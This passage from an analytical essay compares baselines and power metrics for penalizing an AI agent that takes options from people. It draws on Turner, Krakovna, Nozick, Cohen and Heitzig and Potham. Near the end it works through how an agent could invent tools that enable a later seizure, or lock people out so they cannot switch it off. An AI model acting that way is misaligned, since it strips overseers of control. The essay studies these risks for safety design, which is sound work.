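The agent receives a penalty of 1 for opening the door, because opening it and then standing still would break the vase. This penalty applies whether or not the agent later closes the door. Once outside, the agent compares its choices with standing still beside the open door, in which case the vase will break. Leaving the door open therefore adds no further penalty, and closing it doesn't reduce the earlier one. If the penalty also counts gains, closing the door adds another 1 for saving the vase, as Turner pointed out on AXRP. The agent has a reason to close the door only if it is compared with an agent that never acted.

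Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend that older baseline. They point out that closing the door is also offsetting, but it differs from throwing away the rescued vase because opening the door was only a means to the task, while saving the vase was the task itself. Filan raised this distinction with Turner and also suggested another, that perhaps an agent should undo what the wind does in response to its actions but leave alone what people do. Turner could imagine either distinction working in practice, but he doubted that either separated the cases cleanly and expected that an agent could exploit the borderline ones.

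Naiff and Goel propose a compromise in which the agent chooses a whole plan for some period and compares it with doing nothing for that period. If the period covers the trip to the shop, the agent closes the door. If it is much shorter than a year, the agent has no reason to undo last year's cure. They think some short-term offsetting is useful, and undoing old changes is more dangerous because people will have made decisions that depend on those changes. The compromise still misses harm that arrives after the period ends, so somebody has to choose how long the period should be.

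In some situations doing nothing is a disaster. Naiff and Goel mention a self-driving car about to enter a bend, where doing nothing means a crash. A passenger who would otherwise die has very little to lose, so a penalty on losses would barely discourage the car from saving their life with a manoeuvre that needlessly broke their legs.

### The AI switched off

Non-obstruction compares what happens when the AI runs with what would happen if it were never turned on. In the workshop, this baseline usually gives the same figures as one where the agent is present but never acts. The two can differ if people respond to the machine's presence, for example by putting off a repair because they expect it to help. Under the non-obstruction baseline, capture means that people have less than they would have had without the AI.

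Turner noticed an awkward consequence when he proposed the condition. If people are doomed even with the AI off, because somebody else's unfriendly AI will arrive soon afterwards, then an AI that kills them first does not count as obstructing them.

The problem arises even when the human's loss isn't certain. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival machine will take all three of the human's tools this year if our agent stays off. The human's attainable utility for each goal is then 0.1, so the penalty for our agent taking all three is 0.3 instead of 3. To block a seizure worth 1 to the agent's task, λ has to exceed 3.3 instead of 0.33. The more dangerous the agent thinks its rivals are, the smaller its penalty for taking the tools itself. An AI company that believes a less careful competitor is close behind could make the same argument about its own conduct.

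A designer could instead use a baseline in which neither the agent nor the rival acts. The human keeps all three tools in that baseline, so the penalty for taking them is back to 3. But suppose the agent has to use up tool 3 to stop the rival. The human ends the year with two tools instead of probably none, yet the agent is penalized for a loss of one. I think a designer who mainly fears seizure should accept that penalty, because an agent that is really trying to protect the human's tools can ask before using one.

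### An AI that acts at random

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures a bystander's loss against an assistant that chooses its moves at random. The room, the people and the assistant's body stay the same, and only its behavior changes. If the assistant gets in people's way just by being there, it does so in both cases, so the difference isolates the effect of what it has learned. Under this baseline, capture is the control the bystander loses because the assistant acts with a purpose.

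In one of the study's layouts, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could move any box but never moved that one, since the user never had a goal in the corner. The researchers count this as disempowerment by omission. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by accident. If it had a 5% chance of doing so at each step, for instance, the bystander would be free within 20 steps about 64% of the time. With this random assistant as the baseline, that chance of being freed counts as something the bystander already had.

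Leaving the box in place takes no options from the bystander, compared with a baseline in which the assistant does nothing. Perhaps the assistant should have freed the bystander, but that would be a duty to help, and capture as defined here means taking options away.

In the workshop, suppose the random agent is equally likely to do nothing or any of the five acts. The human then keeps each of tools 1, 2 and 3 in five cases out of six, and gets each of tools 5 and 6 in two cases out of six. The seizure leaves the human with only tool 1 of these five. Compared with the random agent, that is a loss of 5/6 of a goal for each of tools 2 and 3 and 2/6 for each of tools 5 and 6, or about 2.33 goals in all. The shared invention causes no loss. Under this baseline, even an agent that does nothing counts as taking 0.67 goals from the human, because a random agent would sometimes have invented the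 new tools and shared them.

A random-policy baseline can also be too lenient. A robot that moves at random through a china shop breaks a great deal, so a purposeful robot that breaks slightly less would appear to take nothing from the owner. The study uses a random policy as a control to test what training does to an assistant, which is reasonable, but it is a poor baseline for measuring what people already own.

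### The tools the human would have made

The pre-emptive invention takes away nothing the human can do with today's tools, so a penalty measured against those tools doesn't block it at any λ. But it leaves them able to reach two fewer goals than they could have with the tools they would have held next year without the AI. Against that baseline, any λ above 0.5 blocks the invention if it is worth 1 to the agent's task.

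Attainable utility in the strict sense gives a figure between these two, because it counts what a party could get later, discounted for the delay. If γ is 0.9 per month and the human is certain to finish the tools in twelve months, each goal is worth 0.9¹², or about 0.28, today. The loss is then about 0.56, but it would be close to 2 if γ were very close to 1. The choice of γ, which the designer may have made for other reasons, therefore determines how much of next year's work counts as something the human already has.

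The comparison with next year seems fairer to the human, but it relies on a forecast. If the human has only a 50% chance of succeeding, the expected loss is 1, and a λ of 1.5 blocks the act. If the tools were beyond the human's ability, the penalty has blocked an invention to protect something the human would never have had. Nobody can check this afterwards, whether or not the agent acts, because its decision determines which of the two histories happens.

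Krakovna and colleagues raise a related difficulty about chance events. In their example, a person walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. An agent should leave the person alone when the vase is going to break, and should avoid breaking it itself when it would otherwise survive. To do both, the agent has to compare its act with what would have happened on that occasion, rather than with an average over what might have happened. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation, where the designer can replay the same random events.

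The human's expected loss grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose the human has a 20% chance of inventing the tools in any given year. Over one year, the human loses 0.4 goals in expectation because of the agent's act. Over ten years, the human's chance of success is about 89%, and the expected loss is about 1.8 goals. With a long enough forecast, nearly any invention that discourages others from working on the same thing counts as capture, since somebody would have made it eventually. A baseline of present holdings avoids this, but it ignores work that people are about to finish.

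### Nozick's water hole and his researcher

Philosophers met this problem in arguments about property. John Locke held that people may take unowned things for themselves if they leave "enough and as good" for others. In chapter 7 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick reads this condition, known as the Lockean proviso, as a ban on making others worse off. Taking something unowned doesn't give you a full property right in it if doing so makes people who can no longer use it freely worse off. Nozick compares their position, roughly, with how they would fare if the thing had stayed open to everyone.

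So nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what they like for the water. The same applies to someone who owns one of many water holes if all the others dry up. Nozick adds in a note that the case would be different if the owner's special precautions had kept the hole from drying up. Water that exists only because of somebody's effort is closer to an invention.

A medical researcher who makes a new drug and refuses to sell it except on their own terms doesn't violate the proviso, because the ingredients are easy to get and other people can still do everything they could do before. In the workshop's terms, taking the water hole is a seizure, and refusing to sell the drug is withholding an invention. In both cases, Nozick's test gives the same result as a penalty on losses from present holdings, however badly the patients need the drug.

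He also considers what people would have come to hold. A patent takes something from anyone who invents the same thing independently, but not from people who would never have had the invention otherwise. He concludes that independent inventors should be free to use and sell what they have made, though they may have to prove they made it on their own. People who have heard of an invention rarely try to reinvent it, so he also suggests that patents should expire after roughly the time somebody else would have needed to invent it.

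Under this approach, the agent in the pre-emptive invention example is allowed to make tools 5 and 6 and keep them, but not to stop the human from making another pair. If its invention has discouraged the human from trying, its exclusive hold on the tools should end after about a year, when the human would have had them anyway. The forecast is still uncertain, but an error now moves this deadline by some months instead of making an invention count as theft.

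In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, G. A. Cohen (1995) objects that Nozick's baseline is far too low. He imagines two people, A and B, who live off land that nobody owns. To put numbers on the case, suppose each gets 10 a year from it. A encloses all the land, organizes the work better, pays B a wage of 11 and keeps 25. B has more than before, so the proviso is satisfied. But B might have enclosed the land first and paid A the wage, and might even have run it better. They might also have owned it jointly and shared the extra 16. Nozick compares A's act only with leaving the land as it was, so whoever moves first can keep nearly all the gain. Cohen adds that B now has to work under A's orders, which a comparison of incomes leaves out.

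The objection has some force for AI agents, which may well reach many opportunities first. If the baseline is the world without the AI, an agent could take every new opportunity and leave people no better or worse off than they were.

Nozick argues for keeping the baseline low. If losing the chance to take something counted as a loss, nobody could rightfully take any land in a world where land is limited. Whoever took the last free plot would wrong everyone who came later. The person before them would also do wrong, because the only plot they left was one that nobody could rightfully take, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first person. David Schmidtz adds that latecomers usually do better than the first arrivals, because the people who took the land made it produce far more than it did when nobody owned it.

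A designer faces the same regress. If people already own whatever they might have invented, the agent can hardly invent anything. Nozick's argument shows that the highest baseline is unusable, but it doesn't show that the lowest one is fair, and Cohen's joint ownership falls between them. For a penalty meant to stop seizure, I would start from what people hold now, including anything the agent has given them, and add work they are visibly about to finish. How people should share the gains from new inventions also matters, but it should be decided separately from this baseline.

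### A dispute over an enzyme

It can be hard to say who held which options even when everyone involved is available for comment. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that the company's AI model had discovered a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA, and they occur in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for each enzyme sits beside a row of repeated DNA sequences. This pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

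Scripps News reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, which Anthropic narrowed to the 20 most compelling. In Anthropic's paper on the work, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say that session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats by reading the DNA directly.

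Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is named as a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for years, and he had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes. He was concerned that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. He says the group had also identified the repeats more than a year earlier, using the same public data that Anthropic's agents later analysed.

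Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that the company acknowledged earlier research had identified the enzyme and claimed only the pattern beside it as new. There is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. He told CNN that he couldn't prove it had, and that he thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

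Suppose the Copenhagen group had two goals, to study the enzymes and to be the first to describe them in print. It can still study them. If the baseline is what the group held in September, it has lost little, since it had not yet published anything. If the baseline is a forecast in which Anthropic never ran the search, the group has probably lost the chance to be first. Both results are the same whether Claude found the pattern unaided or drew on Mestre's drafts, even though the announcement would be an invention that preceded someone else's in the first case and at least partly a capture in the second.

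Nozick's exception for independent inventors would separate the two cases, but applying it requires evidence of how the inventor reached the result. Anthropic holds most of that evidence. According to The Irish Times, the company's report didn't give the precise prompts its scientists had used, and Mestre said that nobody could be sure without looking more closely at what the AI had done.

In November Mestre pointed to a second overlap, according to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic had used Claude to look for bacterial and viral versions of vaults, hollow protein structures found in animal and plant cells. Mestre had been writing software, also with Claude's help, to model how such proteins assemble. Anthropic again denied that his work had influenced its own. This time its scientists had also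 made the proteins in the laboratory, which added something new even if somebody else had the idea first. Of the 44 genes they tested, seven produced structures that looked like vaults.

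## Counting new options and weighing winners against losers

Once a designer has decided what people already hold, the losses from an act are easy to name. The displacing invention takes goal 1 away from the human and adds goals 5 and 6. Whether the gains make up for the loss depends on how the designer counts options, and the question gets harder when one person receives the new tools and another loses a trade. A penalty on losses avoids the question by giving gains no weight.

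### Options that are missing from the list

The penalty that listed only goals 1 to 4 didn't block the agent's inventions because it couldn't count goals 5 and 6. Any measure with a fixed list of goals or states misses gains outside that list, however useful they are, whether the designer wrote the list or it came from the agent's model of the world.

When the measure covers the human's options, an incomplete list of goals makes some inventions look worse than they are. Suppose the list again contains only goals 1 to 4, because nobody has thought of goals 5 and 6 yet. The shared invention then leaves the human's count at three. The displacing invention lowers it from three to two, because the list includes the goal the human loses but omits both goals the human gains. With all six goals on the list, the displacing invention raises the count from three to four. Real lists would probably err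 in the same direction, since people can write down the trades that exist but not the ones an invention will make possible.

Since no machine could use Turner's original list of every computable goal, a practical designer would add goals 5 and 6 once somebody had invented the tools. Adding them can change scores the designer has already relied on. If power is an average over the listed goals, the human's three tools give a power of 3/4 on the short list and 3/6 on the long one, although nothing in the workshop has changed. The seizure lowers the human's power by 2/4 on the short list and 2/6 on the long one. To block a seizure worth 1 to the agent's task, λ has to exceed 2 before the extension and 3 after it. A designer who had set λ to 2.5 would therefore start permitting the seizure by adding the two goals.

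Adding up goals instead of averaging them avoids this, because a goal that the human can't attain adds zero. But the total still depends on how finely the designer divides the goals. Suppose tool 1 is a drill, and the designer splits goal 1 into drilling wood, drilling metal and drilling stone. With this split, the human can attain five goals before the displacing invention and four after it, so the invention counts as a loss of one goal instead of a gain of one.

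### Three axioms that lead to counting

Economists met the counting problem when they tried to compare how much freedom of choice different people have. They call the collection of options from which a person can pick one an opportunity set. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three plausible axioms for ranking such sets:

- **No choice:** all sets with a single option rank equally, whatever the option is, because none of them offers a choice.
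- **Monotonicity:** two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other.

They proved that anyone who accepts all three must rank sets only by the number of options. For example, suppose one person can use a drill or a saw, and another can use a hammer or a chisel. A drill alone ranks equal to a hammer alone, so if we add a saw to both, drill and saw rank equal to hammer and saw. A saw alone ranks equal to a chisel alone, so if we add a hammer to both, hammer and saw rank equal to hammer and chisel. The two people therefore have equal freedom.

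We can swap options one at a time like this in sets of any size, so all sets of the same size rank equally. By monotonicity and independence, any set ranks above the same set with one option removed. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the result a naive principle.

Suppose a weaver has ten options, one of which is to earn a living at a loom. An agent introduces a machine that ends the demand for hand-woven cloth, and it also introduces five new flavours of lemonade. The weaver now has fourteen options and, by this ranking, more freedom than before, because each new flavour counts as much as the lost livelihood.

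One could reply that the theorem is about freedom, not about how well off anyone is. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), distinguishes the two. Suppose someone prefers option x to option y. If we rank sets only by the freedom they offer, having only x ties with having only y, and having both beats either. If we also care about what the person ends up with, having only x beats having only y. So a designer can reasonably reject the no-choice axiom.

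But rejecting the axiom requires knowing that x is better than y, and Turner deliberately left that kind of knowledge out of his penalty. A person who can only weave and a person who can only drink lemonade would score the same on a measure with no information about what people value. A value-free impact measure can therefore hardly avoid this axiom, even though it seems the least acceptable one for a weaver.

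### Weighting options by difference or value

Independence also has a problem, which Bervoets and Gravel (2006) illustrate with a travel example in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*. Suppose someone who can travel only by blue car is exactly as free as someone who can travel only by train. If we give both of them the option of a red car, independence requires that they still rank equally. But a choice between a red car and a train seems to offer more than a choice between a red car and a blue one.

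This suggests counting kinds of options instead of individual options. Bervoets and Gravel describe a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu, which groups similar options and counts the groups. If the weaver could already buy lemonade, the new flavours join an existing group, so the weaver has lost one group and gained none. If lemonade itself is new, the weaver has lost one group and gained one, so the result is a tie. Grouping stops near-copies from inflating the count, but it counts every group equally, even if one matters more than another.

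Bervoets and Gravel's own rule ranks a set by its two most dissimilar options. It needs only an ordering of pairs from most to least different, with no numbers. In their example, walking and taking the train are the most different ways to travel, so the rule gives a person who can do both the same diversity as someone who can also cycle and drive. An agent under a penalty based on this rule could take away the bicycle and the car without penalty. Bervoets and Gravel call this focus on a single pair the rule's biggest weakness, and they suggest using the next most dissimilar pairs to break ties. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, had compared counting options with ranking sets by the range their options span, and looked for ways to resolve conflicts between the two.

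A more flexible method gives values to attributes. *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (Sher, 2015) builds on work by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe in which the value of a set of options is the sum of the values of all the attributes that at least one option has. For travel options, the attributes might be fast, comfortable and cheap. Suppose that "earns a living" is worth 10 and "refreshing" is worth 1, and that the weaver had no other way to get either. Losing the loom subtracts 10. The five flavours share the attribute "refreshing", so together they add 1, and the weaver is worse off by 9.

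Most people would want that verdict, but it depends on the 10, which somebody had to supply. Sher lists the judgments his approach requires, including which attributes matter, how much each matters, and how to combine the interests of different people. Bervoets and Gravel doubt that even biologists could supply numbers like these for species. Most biologists would agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon, but probably not that they differ exactly twice as much.

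The designer might hope to learn the weights from what people actually choose. Sher has an example that counts against relying on this alone. Ann is so loyal to her government that she would never criticize it. If the value of an option depends only on the chance that she will want to use it, the government can take away her right to criticize at no cost. Sher therefore combines two values:

value of a set = α × (value for what the person may want) + (1 − α) × (value of access in itself)

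Here α is between 0 and 1, and choosing it is another value judgment.

Impact measures were meant to avoid such judgments, but a few rough ones may be tolerable. In the weaver's case, any weight above 1 for a livelihood leads to the same verdict, so the designer doesn't need to know whether the right figure is 10 or 100. The choice is harder when both sides matter, as when a new medicine puts a hundred herbalists out of work.

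### Measuring one person's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use a measure of human power that doesn't depend on what people value, and put most of the ethical judgment into how it combines different people's power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from axioms. They intend an AI agent to increase this measure, so it rewards option creation directly, but a designer could also penalize decreases in it. They argue that people's goals change and that an agent can't reliably identify them. They think an approach based on human values would require the agent to understand even more about what things mean to people.

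A goal in their framework is the set of world states in which the person would count the goal as attained. The list of goals must satisfy an axiom they call coverage, which requires every state in the agent's model to belong to at least one goal. This prevents an outcome in the model from being worthless just because no goal includes it. But a state missing from the model still belongs to no goal, so an unforeseen invention still scores nothing.

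The calculation begins with a person's capability C to attain one goal. If the world is already in a state that satisfies the goal, C is 1. If the process has ended without satisfying it, C is 0. Otherwise:

C = γ × E[ C at the next step ]

C is in effect the probability that the person will reach the goal, discounted by γ, as before, for each step it takes. The agent calculates C from a human policy function, as in Turner's non-obstruction, and this function can include people's mistakes, habits and expectations of others.

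C also depends on what everyone else is likely to do. Sher compares owning a bicycle with sharing one that somebody else is using a third of the time. The shared bicycle gives you a two-thirds chance of reaching any destination. The workshop's shared invention gave both parties full use of tools 5 and 6, which is right if each party gets its own copy of each but too generous if they have to share one of each.

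The next step combines a person's capabilities for all goals into individual power, I:

I = log₂( Σ C^ζ )

The sum runs over the goals on the list, and ζ, which is above 1, makes the measure favour reliability. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham favour, two certain goals add up to 2, while four goals with a one-half chance each add up to 4 × (1/2)² = 1. If a person can be sure of attaining any one of k goals, I is log₂ k, ignoring the small discount for delay. Power in this sense is measured in bits, and one bit is a free choice between two goals.

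In the workshop, the human starts with three goals, or 1.58 bits of power. The seizure reduces the human's power to 0 bits, and the shared invention raises it to 2.32. The withheld invention leaves it unchanged, as does the pre-emptive invention if we compare with today's tools. In these four cases, the metric agrees with a penalty on the human's losses. But the displacing invention raises the human's power to 2 bits, so the metric, like empowerment, doesn't protect goal 1.

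That follows from an axiom called neutrality, under which I depends only on how many goals the person can attain to each degree, not on which goals they are. So for goals that are certain, the metric ranks a person's situations only by the number of goals, as in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. The weaver's power rises from log₂ 10 to log₂ 14 when the lemonade replaces the loom.

Under another axiom, unreachable-goal invariance, adding a goal that the human cannot attain leaves I unchanged. This fixes part of the problem with lists. The human's three tools give 1.58 bits whether or not the list includes goals 5 and 6, so the designer can add those goals without choosing a new λ.

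Splitting a goal that people can already attain still changes the figures. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the measure can be distorted, or even manipulated, if some goals appear in many more variations than others. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, they consider making every state its own goal so that nobody has to write a list. Their 2025 paper gives a reason to doubt this approach, which is that such a list would work poorly when someone refines the model. For instance, if a more detailed model recorded whether each drill had a red or a blue handle, the number of goals that involve drills would double.

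### When more options reduce power

One result does set a limit on counting. People make more mistakes when they have more to choose from, and Heitzig and Potham's metric takes this into account. Suppose a person faces a menu of k actions, each of which attains a different goal. A standard model of imperfect choice gives the probability that the person picks the right one as

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

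where β represents how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 the choice is random. Individual power is then log₂ of k times this probability raised to the power ζ. Adding an option increases k but makes an error more likely for every goal, and the two effects balance at

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options and gives the person the equivalent of 5.3 certain goals. A menu of 100 gives the equivalent of only 2.8, which is worse than a menu of four. An agent that followed the metric would therefore eventually stop adding flavours of lemonade, whereas an agent that maximized empowerment, which ignores such mistakes, would keep going.

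This doesn't solve the problem in the weaver example. With β = 3, going from ten options to fourteen raises the weaver's power from the equivalent of 4.8 certain goals to 5.2. The metric discourages having too many options, but up to the optimal number it still counts a trivial option as much as a livelihood.

### Combining winners and losers

For several people, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual figures into an aggregate, P:

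P = −log₂( Σ 2^(−ξ × I) )

The sum runs over people, and ξ > 0 sets how much the aggregate favours those with little power. When all goals are certain, a person with k goals adds 1/k^ξ to the sum, and a smaller sum means a higher P. With ξ = 1, going from one goal to two reduces a person's term from 1 to 1/2, while going from ten to eleven reduces it by less than 0.01.

The form of P depends on an axiom called limited trade-off, under which some losses to one person cannot be offset by any gain to another person who started with equal power. With ξ = 1, these include any loss that at least halves the number of goals a person can be certain of achieving. With ξ = 2, they include any loss that leaves the person with less than about 71% of those goals.

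Suppose Ana and Ben each have three certain goals. An invention gives Ana two more and makes one of Ben's tools useless, leaving Ana with five goals and Ben with two. The total rises from six to seven, but with ξ = 1 the terms go from 1/3 + 1/3 to 1/5 + 1/2, and the aggregate falls from 0.585 to 0.515 bits. Ana would need seven goals to outweigh Ben's loss, because six would only bring the sum back to its original value. With ξ = 2, no gain to Ana can outweigh Ben's loss, because his term alone is 1/4 after the invention, which is more than their combined 2/9 before it.

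The table compares the aggregate with two simpler rules. One adds up everybody's goals, and the other forbids any act that leaves someone with fewer goals.

| Goals afterwards (Ana, Ben) | Change in total | P with ξ = 1 | P with ξ = 2 | Does anyone lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 (no invention) | 0 | 0.585 | 2.170 | No |
| 5, 5 | +4 | 1.322 | 3.644 | No |
| 5, 2 | +1 | 0.515 | 1.786 | Yes |
| 7, 2 | +3 | 0.637 | 1.887 | Yes |
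| 100, 1 | +95 | −0.014 | 0.000 | Yes |

A plain sum permits every invention in the table, including one that gives Ana 97 new goals and leaves Ben with only one. If nobody may lose anything, the agent can make only the invention that helps both. That rule would probably have forbidden most important inventions in history, because few left every existing trade intact. Printing put copyists out of work, and cars did the same to carriage-makers. With ξ = 1, the aggregate permits the invention that leaves Ana with seven goals and Ben with two, but rejects the more lopsided one. This seems closer to how people judge such cases.

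If a designer penalizes falls in P, the penalty for displacement is also small. With ξ = 1, going from three goals each to five for one person and two for the other lowers P by 0.07 bits. If the invention is worth 1 to the agent's task, λ has to exceed about 14 to block it. If the agent instead seized two of Ben's tools, P would fall by a full bit, and any λ above 1 would block that. Any λ between 1 and about 14 would therefore stop the theft and allow the invention.

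The agent could also compensate Ben for his loss. If it gave him a copy of one of Ana's new tools, Ana would have five goals and Ben three, P would rise to 0.907, and nobody would have fewer goals than before. The agent is penalized for the lopsided result but not for this one, so it has some reason to share. Ben might still object that he never wanted the new tool, but the metric can't reflect that objection because of its neutrality.

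### Large numbers of small gains

An invention usually has more than one beneficiary, and the protection weakens quickly as their number grows. Heitzig and Potham's Corollary 4.1 shows how far it reaches. Suppose one person goes from 1 bit of power to 0, which means losing their last choice between two goals, and suppose k other people also start with 1 bit each. If

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

then no increase in those k people's power, however large, can make up for the loss.

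With ξ = 1, the value that Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, this protects a person's last choice against one beneficiary but not two. If the person drops from two goals to one while two others go from two to five each, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.4 and the aggregate improves. With ξ = 2, the guarantee covers three beneficiaries. To protect one person's last choice against gains by eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33.

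Setting ξ = 33 is too strict because it also blocks ordinary displacement. If everyone starts with three goals and one person drops to two, even unlimited gains for 600,000 others wouldn't make up for the loss. This is close to a rule that nobody may lose anything.

When ξ is small, minor benefits to many people can outweigh a serious loss to one. Suppose again that everyone starts with three goals. With ξ = 2, no gain to Ana alone could outweigh Ben's loss of one goal, but three people gaining one goal each would. If Ben drops to one goal, outweighing his loss takes 19 people gaining one goal each, or nine with ξ = 1. Because of neutrality, the goal they gain could be a new flavour of lemonade. So although one person's large gain can't easily outweigh the weaver's loss under this metric, small gains to a few dozen customers can.

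People with many options also get less protection. In a footnote to the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham note that with ξ = 1, two extra options for one person can offset the loss of one option by another, as long as both started with the same large number. If the winner started with twice as many options as the loser, it takes five. So in a society where most people have many options, the metric scores trades between equals almost as a plain count would.

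### Taking from those with more

Heitzig and Potham want the aggregate to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. Welfare economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle. Under this principle, the metric gives higher scores to some acts that a penalty on capture is supposed to block.

Suppose one person has 100 goals and another has two. An agent destroys or takes 94 of the first person's goals to give the second person one more. The total number of goals falls from 102 to nine. With ξ = 1, the sum of reciprocals goes from 1/100 + 1/2 to 1/6 + 1/3, so the aggregate rises from 0.97 to 1 bit, and the agent counts this as an improvement.

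Like the joint objective in the bystander study, Heitzig and Potham's objective lets one person's gain offset another's loss, but it favors the weaker party. They acknowledge that their agent might redistribute power between people, but say it isn't clear whether this is undesirable, because the agent would do it only when it increases aggregate power. That position is consistent for someone who wants an AI agent to promote fairness. A designer mainly worried about seizure shouldn't accept it, because the agent would have an ongoing reason to take things from well-off people and would use its own model to estimate who is well off.

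The designer could penalize each person's losses by default and use the aggregate only to decide whether to waive the penalty when a loss comes from an invention that makes an old tool useless. In the workshop, these losses are easy to identify because tool 1 then works for nobody. Outside the workshop, displacement and seizure can look alike, because the weaver's customers still buy cloth but their money now goes to whoever owns the machine.

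### Losses now and gains later

Displaced people sometimes recover, so the result also depends on the period the designer considers. Heitzig and Potham combine present and future into a long-term aggregate, L:

L = −log₂ E[ ( Σ δ^t × 2^(−η × P(t)) )^ρ ]

P(t) is the aggregate t steps from now, and the sum runs over all future steps. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, discounts later steps. A larger η makes the agent prefer steady power over fluctuating power, and a larger ρ makes it avoid uncertain results. At each step the agent tends to choose actions that lead to a higher L. It doesn't always choose the highest, because Heitzig and Potham expect the metric to miss some aspects of power and don't want the agent to push it to extremes.

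In the example of Ana and Ben's invention, with ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1 and δ = 0.9 per year, the sum inside P is 0.667 every year without the invention. With it, the sum is 0.7 while Ben has only two goals. If he eventually retrains and has four goals, the sum falls to 0.45 and stays there. Before discounting, each year of displacement is worse than no invention by 0.033, and each year after that is better by 0.217. Over a long enough future, the agent would go ahead even if Ben's retraining took 19 years. With η = 5 the limit is 13 years, still a large part of a working life.

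The order of aggregation also matters, because the formula adds up people at each moment before it adds up moments. Suppose Ana has five goals and Ben two every year in one town, while in another town they swap places each year. P is the same every year in both towns, so L is the same too, even though Ben always has fewer goals in the first town. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe the reverse order, which works out each person's power over a lifetime before combining people. With ξ = 2 and η = 1, this version ranks the town where Ana and Ben take turns higher. Heitzig and Potham kept the original order mostly for practical reasons, including that it gives the agent something like a reward at every step, which existing learning methods can use. A designer who worries about permanent displacement has a good reason to choose the reverse order.

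### What Heitzig and Potham have tested

The 2026 paper contains proofs, analyses of small invented situations and some hypotheses about behaviour, but no experiments. It leaves testing and practical ways to estimate the metric to a companion paper. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to try to break the approach. They warn that the choice of goals or of the model's level of detail could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate picture that amounts to wishful thinking, particularly about how people behave. They also expect disputes over who counts as human, and they haven't studied how one person's power depends on influencing what others can attain.

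They concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme, citing Corollary 4.1 as an example. They respond that people have certain minimal rights that no benefit to others should override. But for a large population, the corollary looks more weak than extreme, unless ξ is so high that hardly any displacement is allowed.

The 2025 paper includes one small experiment. A simulated robot and a human shared a grid where a locked door blocked the human from part of the space. Any open square could be the human's goal. The robot learned by trial and error, with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, and received no information about which square the human wanted. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

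The robot in that experiment helped without knowing the human's goal, which is encouraging. But the grid had only one human, so the experiment didn't test how ξ weighs people against each other. The robot's model also included the key, the door and every square from the start, so the robot only made known places reachable and never had to value something new.

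## Handling inventions that the AI controls

In Heitzig and Potham's experiment, the robot unlocked a door for the human and then moved out of the way. An agent that makes something new can instead keep it for itself. In the workshop example, the invention that the agent withholds triples the number of goals the agent can attain but takes nothing from the human, so a penalty on human losses stays at zero until the agent uses the new tools against the human.

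### How an invention leads to a later seizure

Suppose tools 2 and 3 together would improve the agent's task by 1, and the designer has set λ to 0.6. The penalty for seizing both is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the agent doesn't seize them. It then invents tools 5 and 6 without any penalty. These make the old tools more useful, so that tools 2 and 3 together would now improve the task by 5. The penalty for seizing them is still 1.2, so the agent seizes them. A λ above 2.5 would have prevented this, but the designer would have had to foresee the agent's inventions to choose it.

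An invention can also weaken the designer's control over the agent. People can raise λ or switch the agent off only while the agent lets them. If tool 5 can lock the workshop from the inside, people may be unable to prevent anything the agent does after the first act that lowers the human's count.

A forecast would let the penalty apply earlier, when the agent makes the invention. If there is a 30% chance that an agent with tools 5 and 6 will later take all three of the human's tools, the expected loss is 0.9 goals, and any λ above about 1.1 blocks an invention worth 1 to the task. But it is unclear where the 30% would come from. If the agent supplies the estimate, an agent that is wrong about its own future conduct will put the chance at zero.

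Some political philosophers think the human may already have lost some freedom. *Digital Domination* (2025) draws on Philip Pettit, for whom one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. This ability makes the weaker party unfree even if the stronger one never uses it. On this account, what the withheld tools do matters a great deal. If tool 5 is a master key, the human now depends on the agent's restraint, whereas keeping a paint sprayer would give the agent no hold over anyone.

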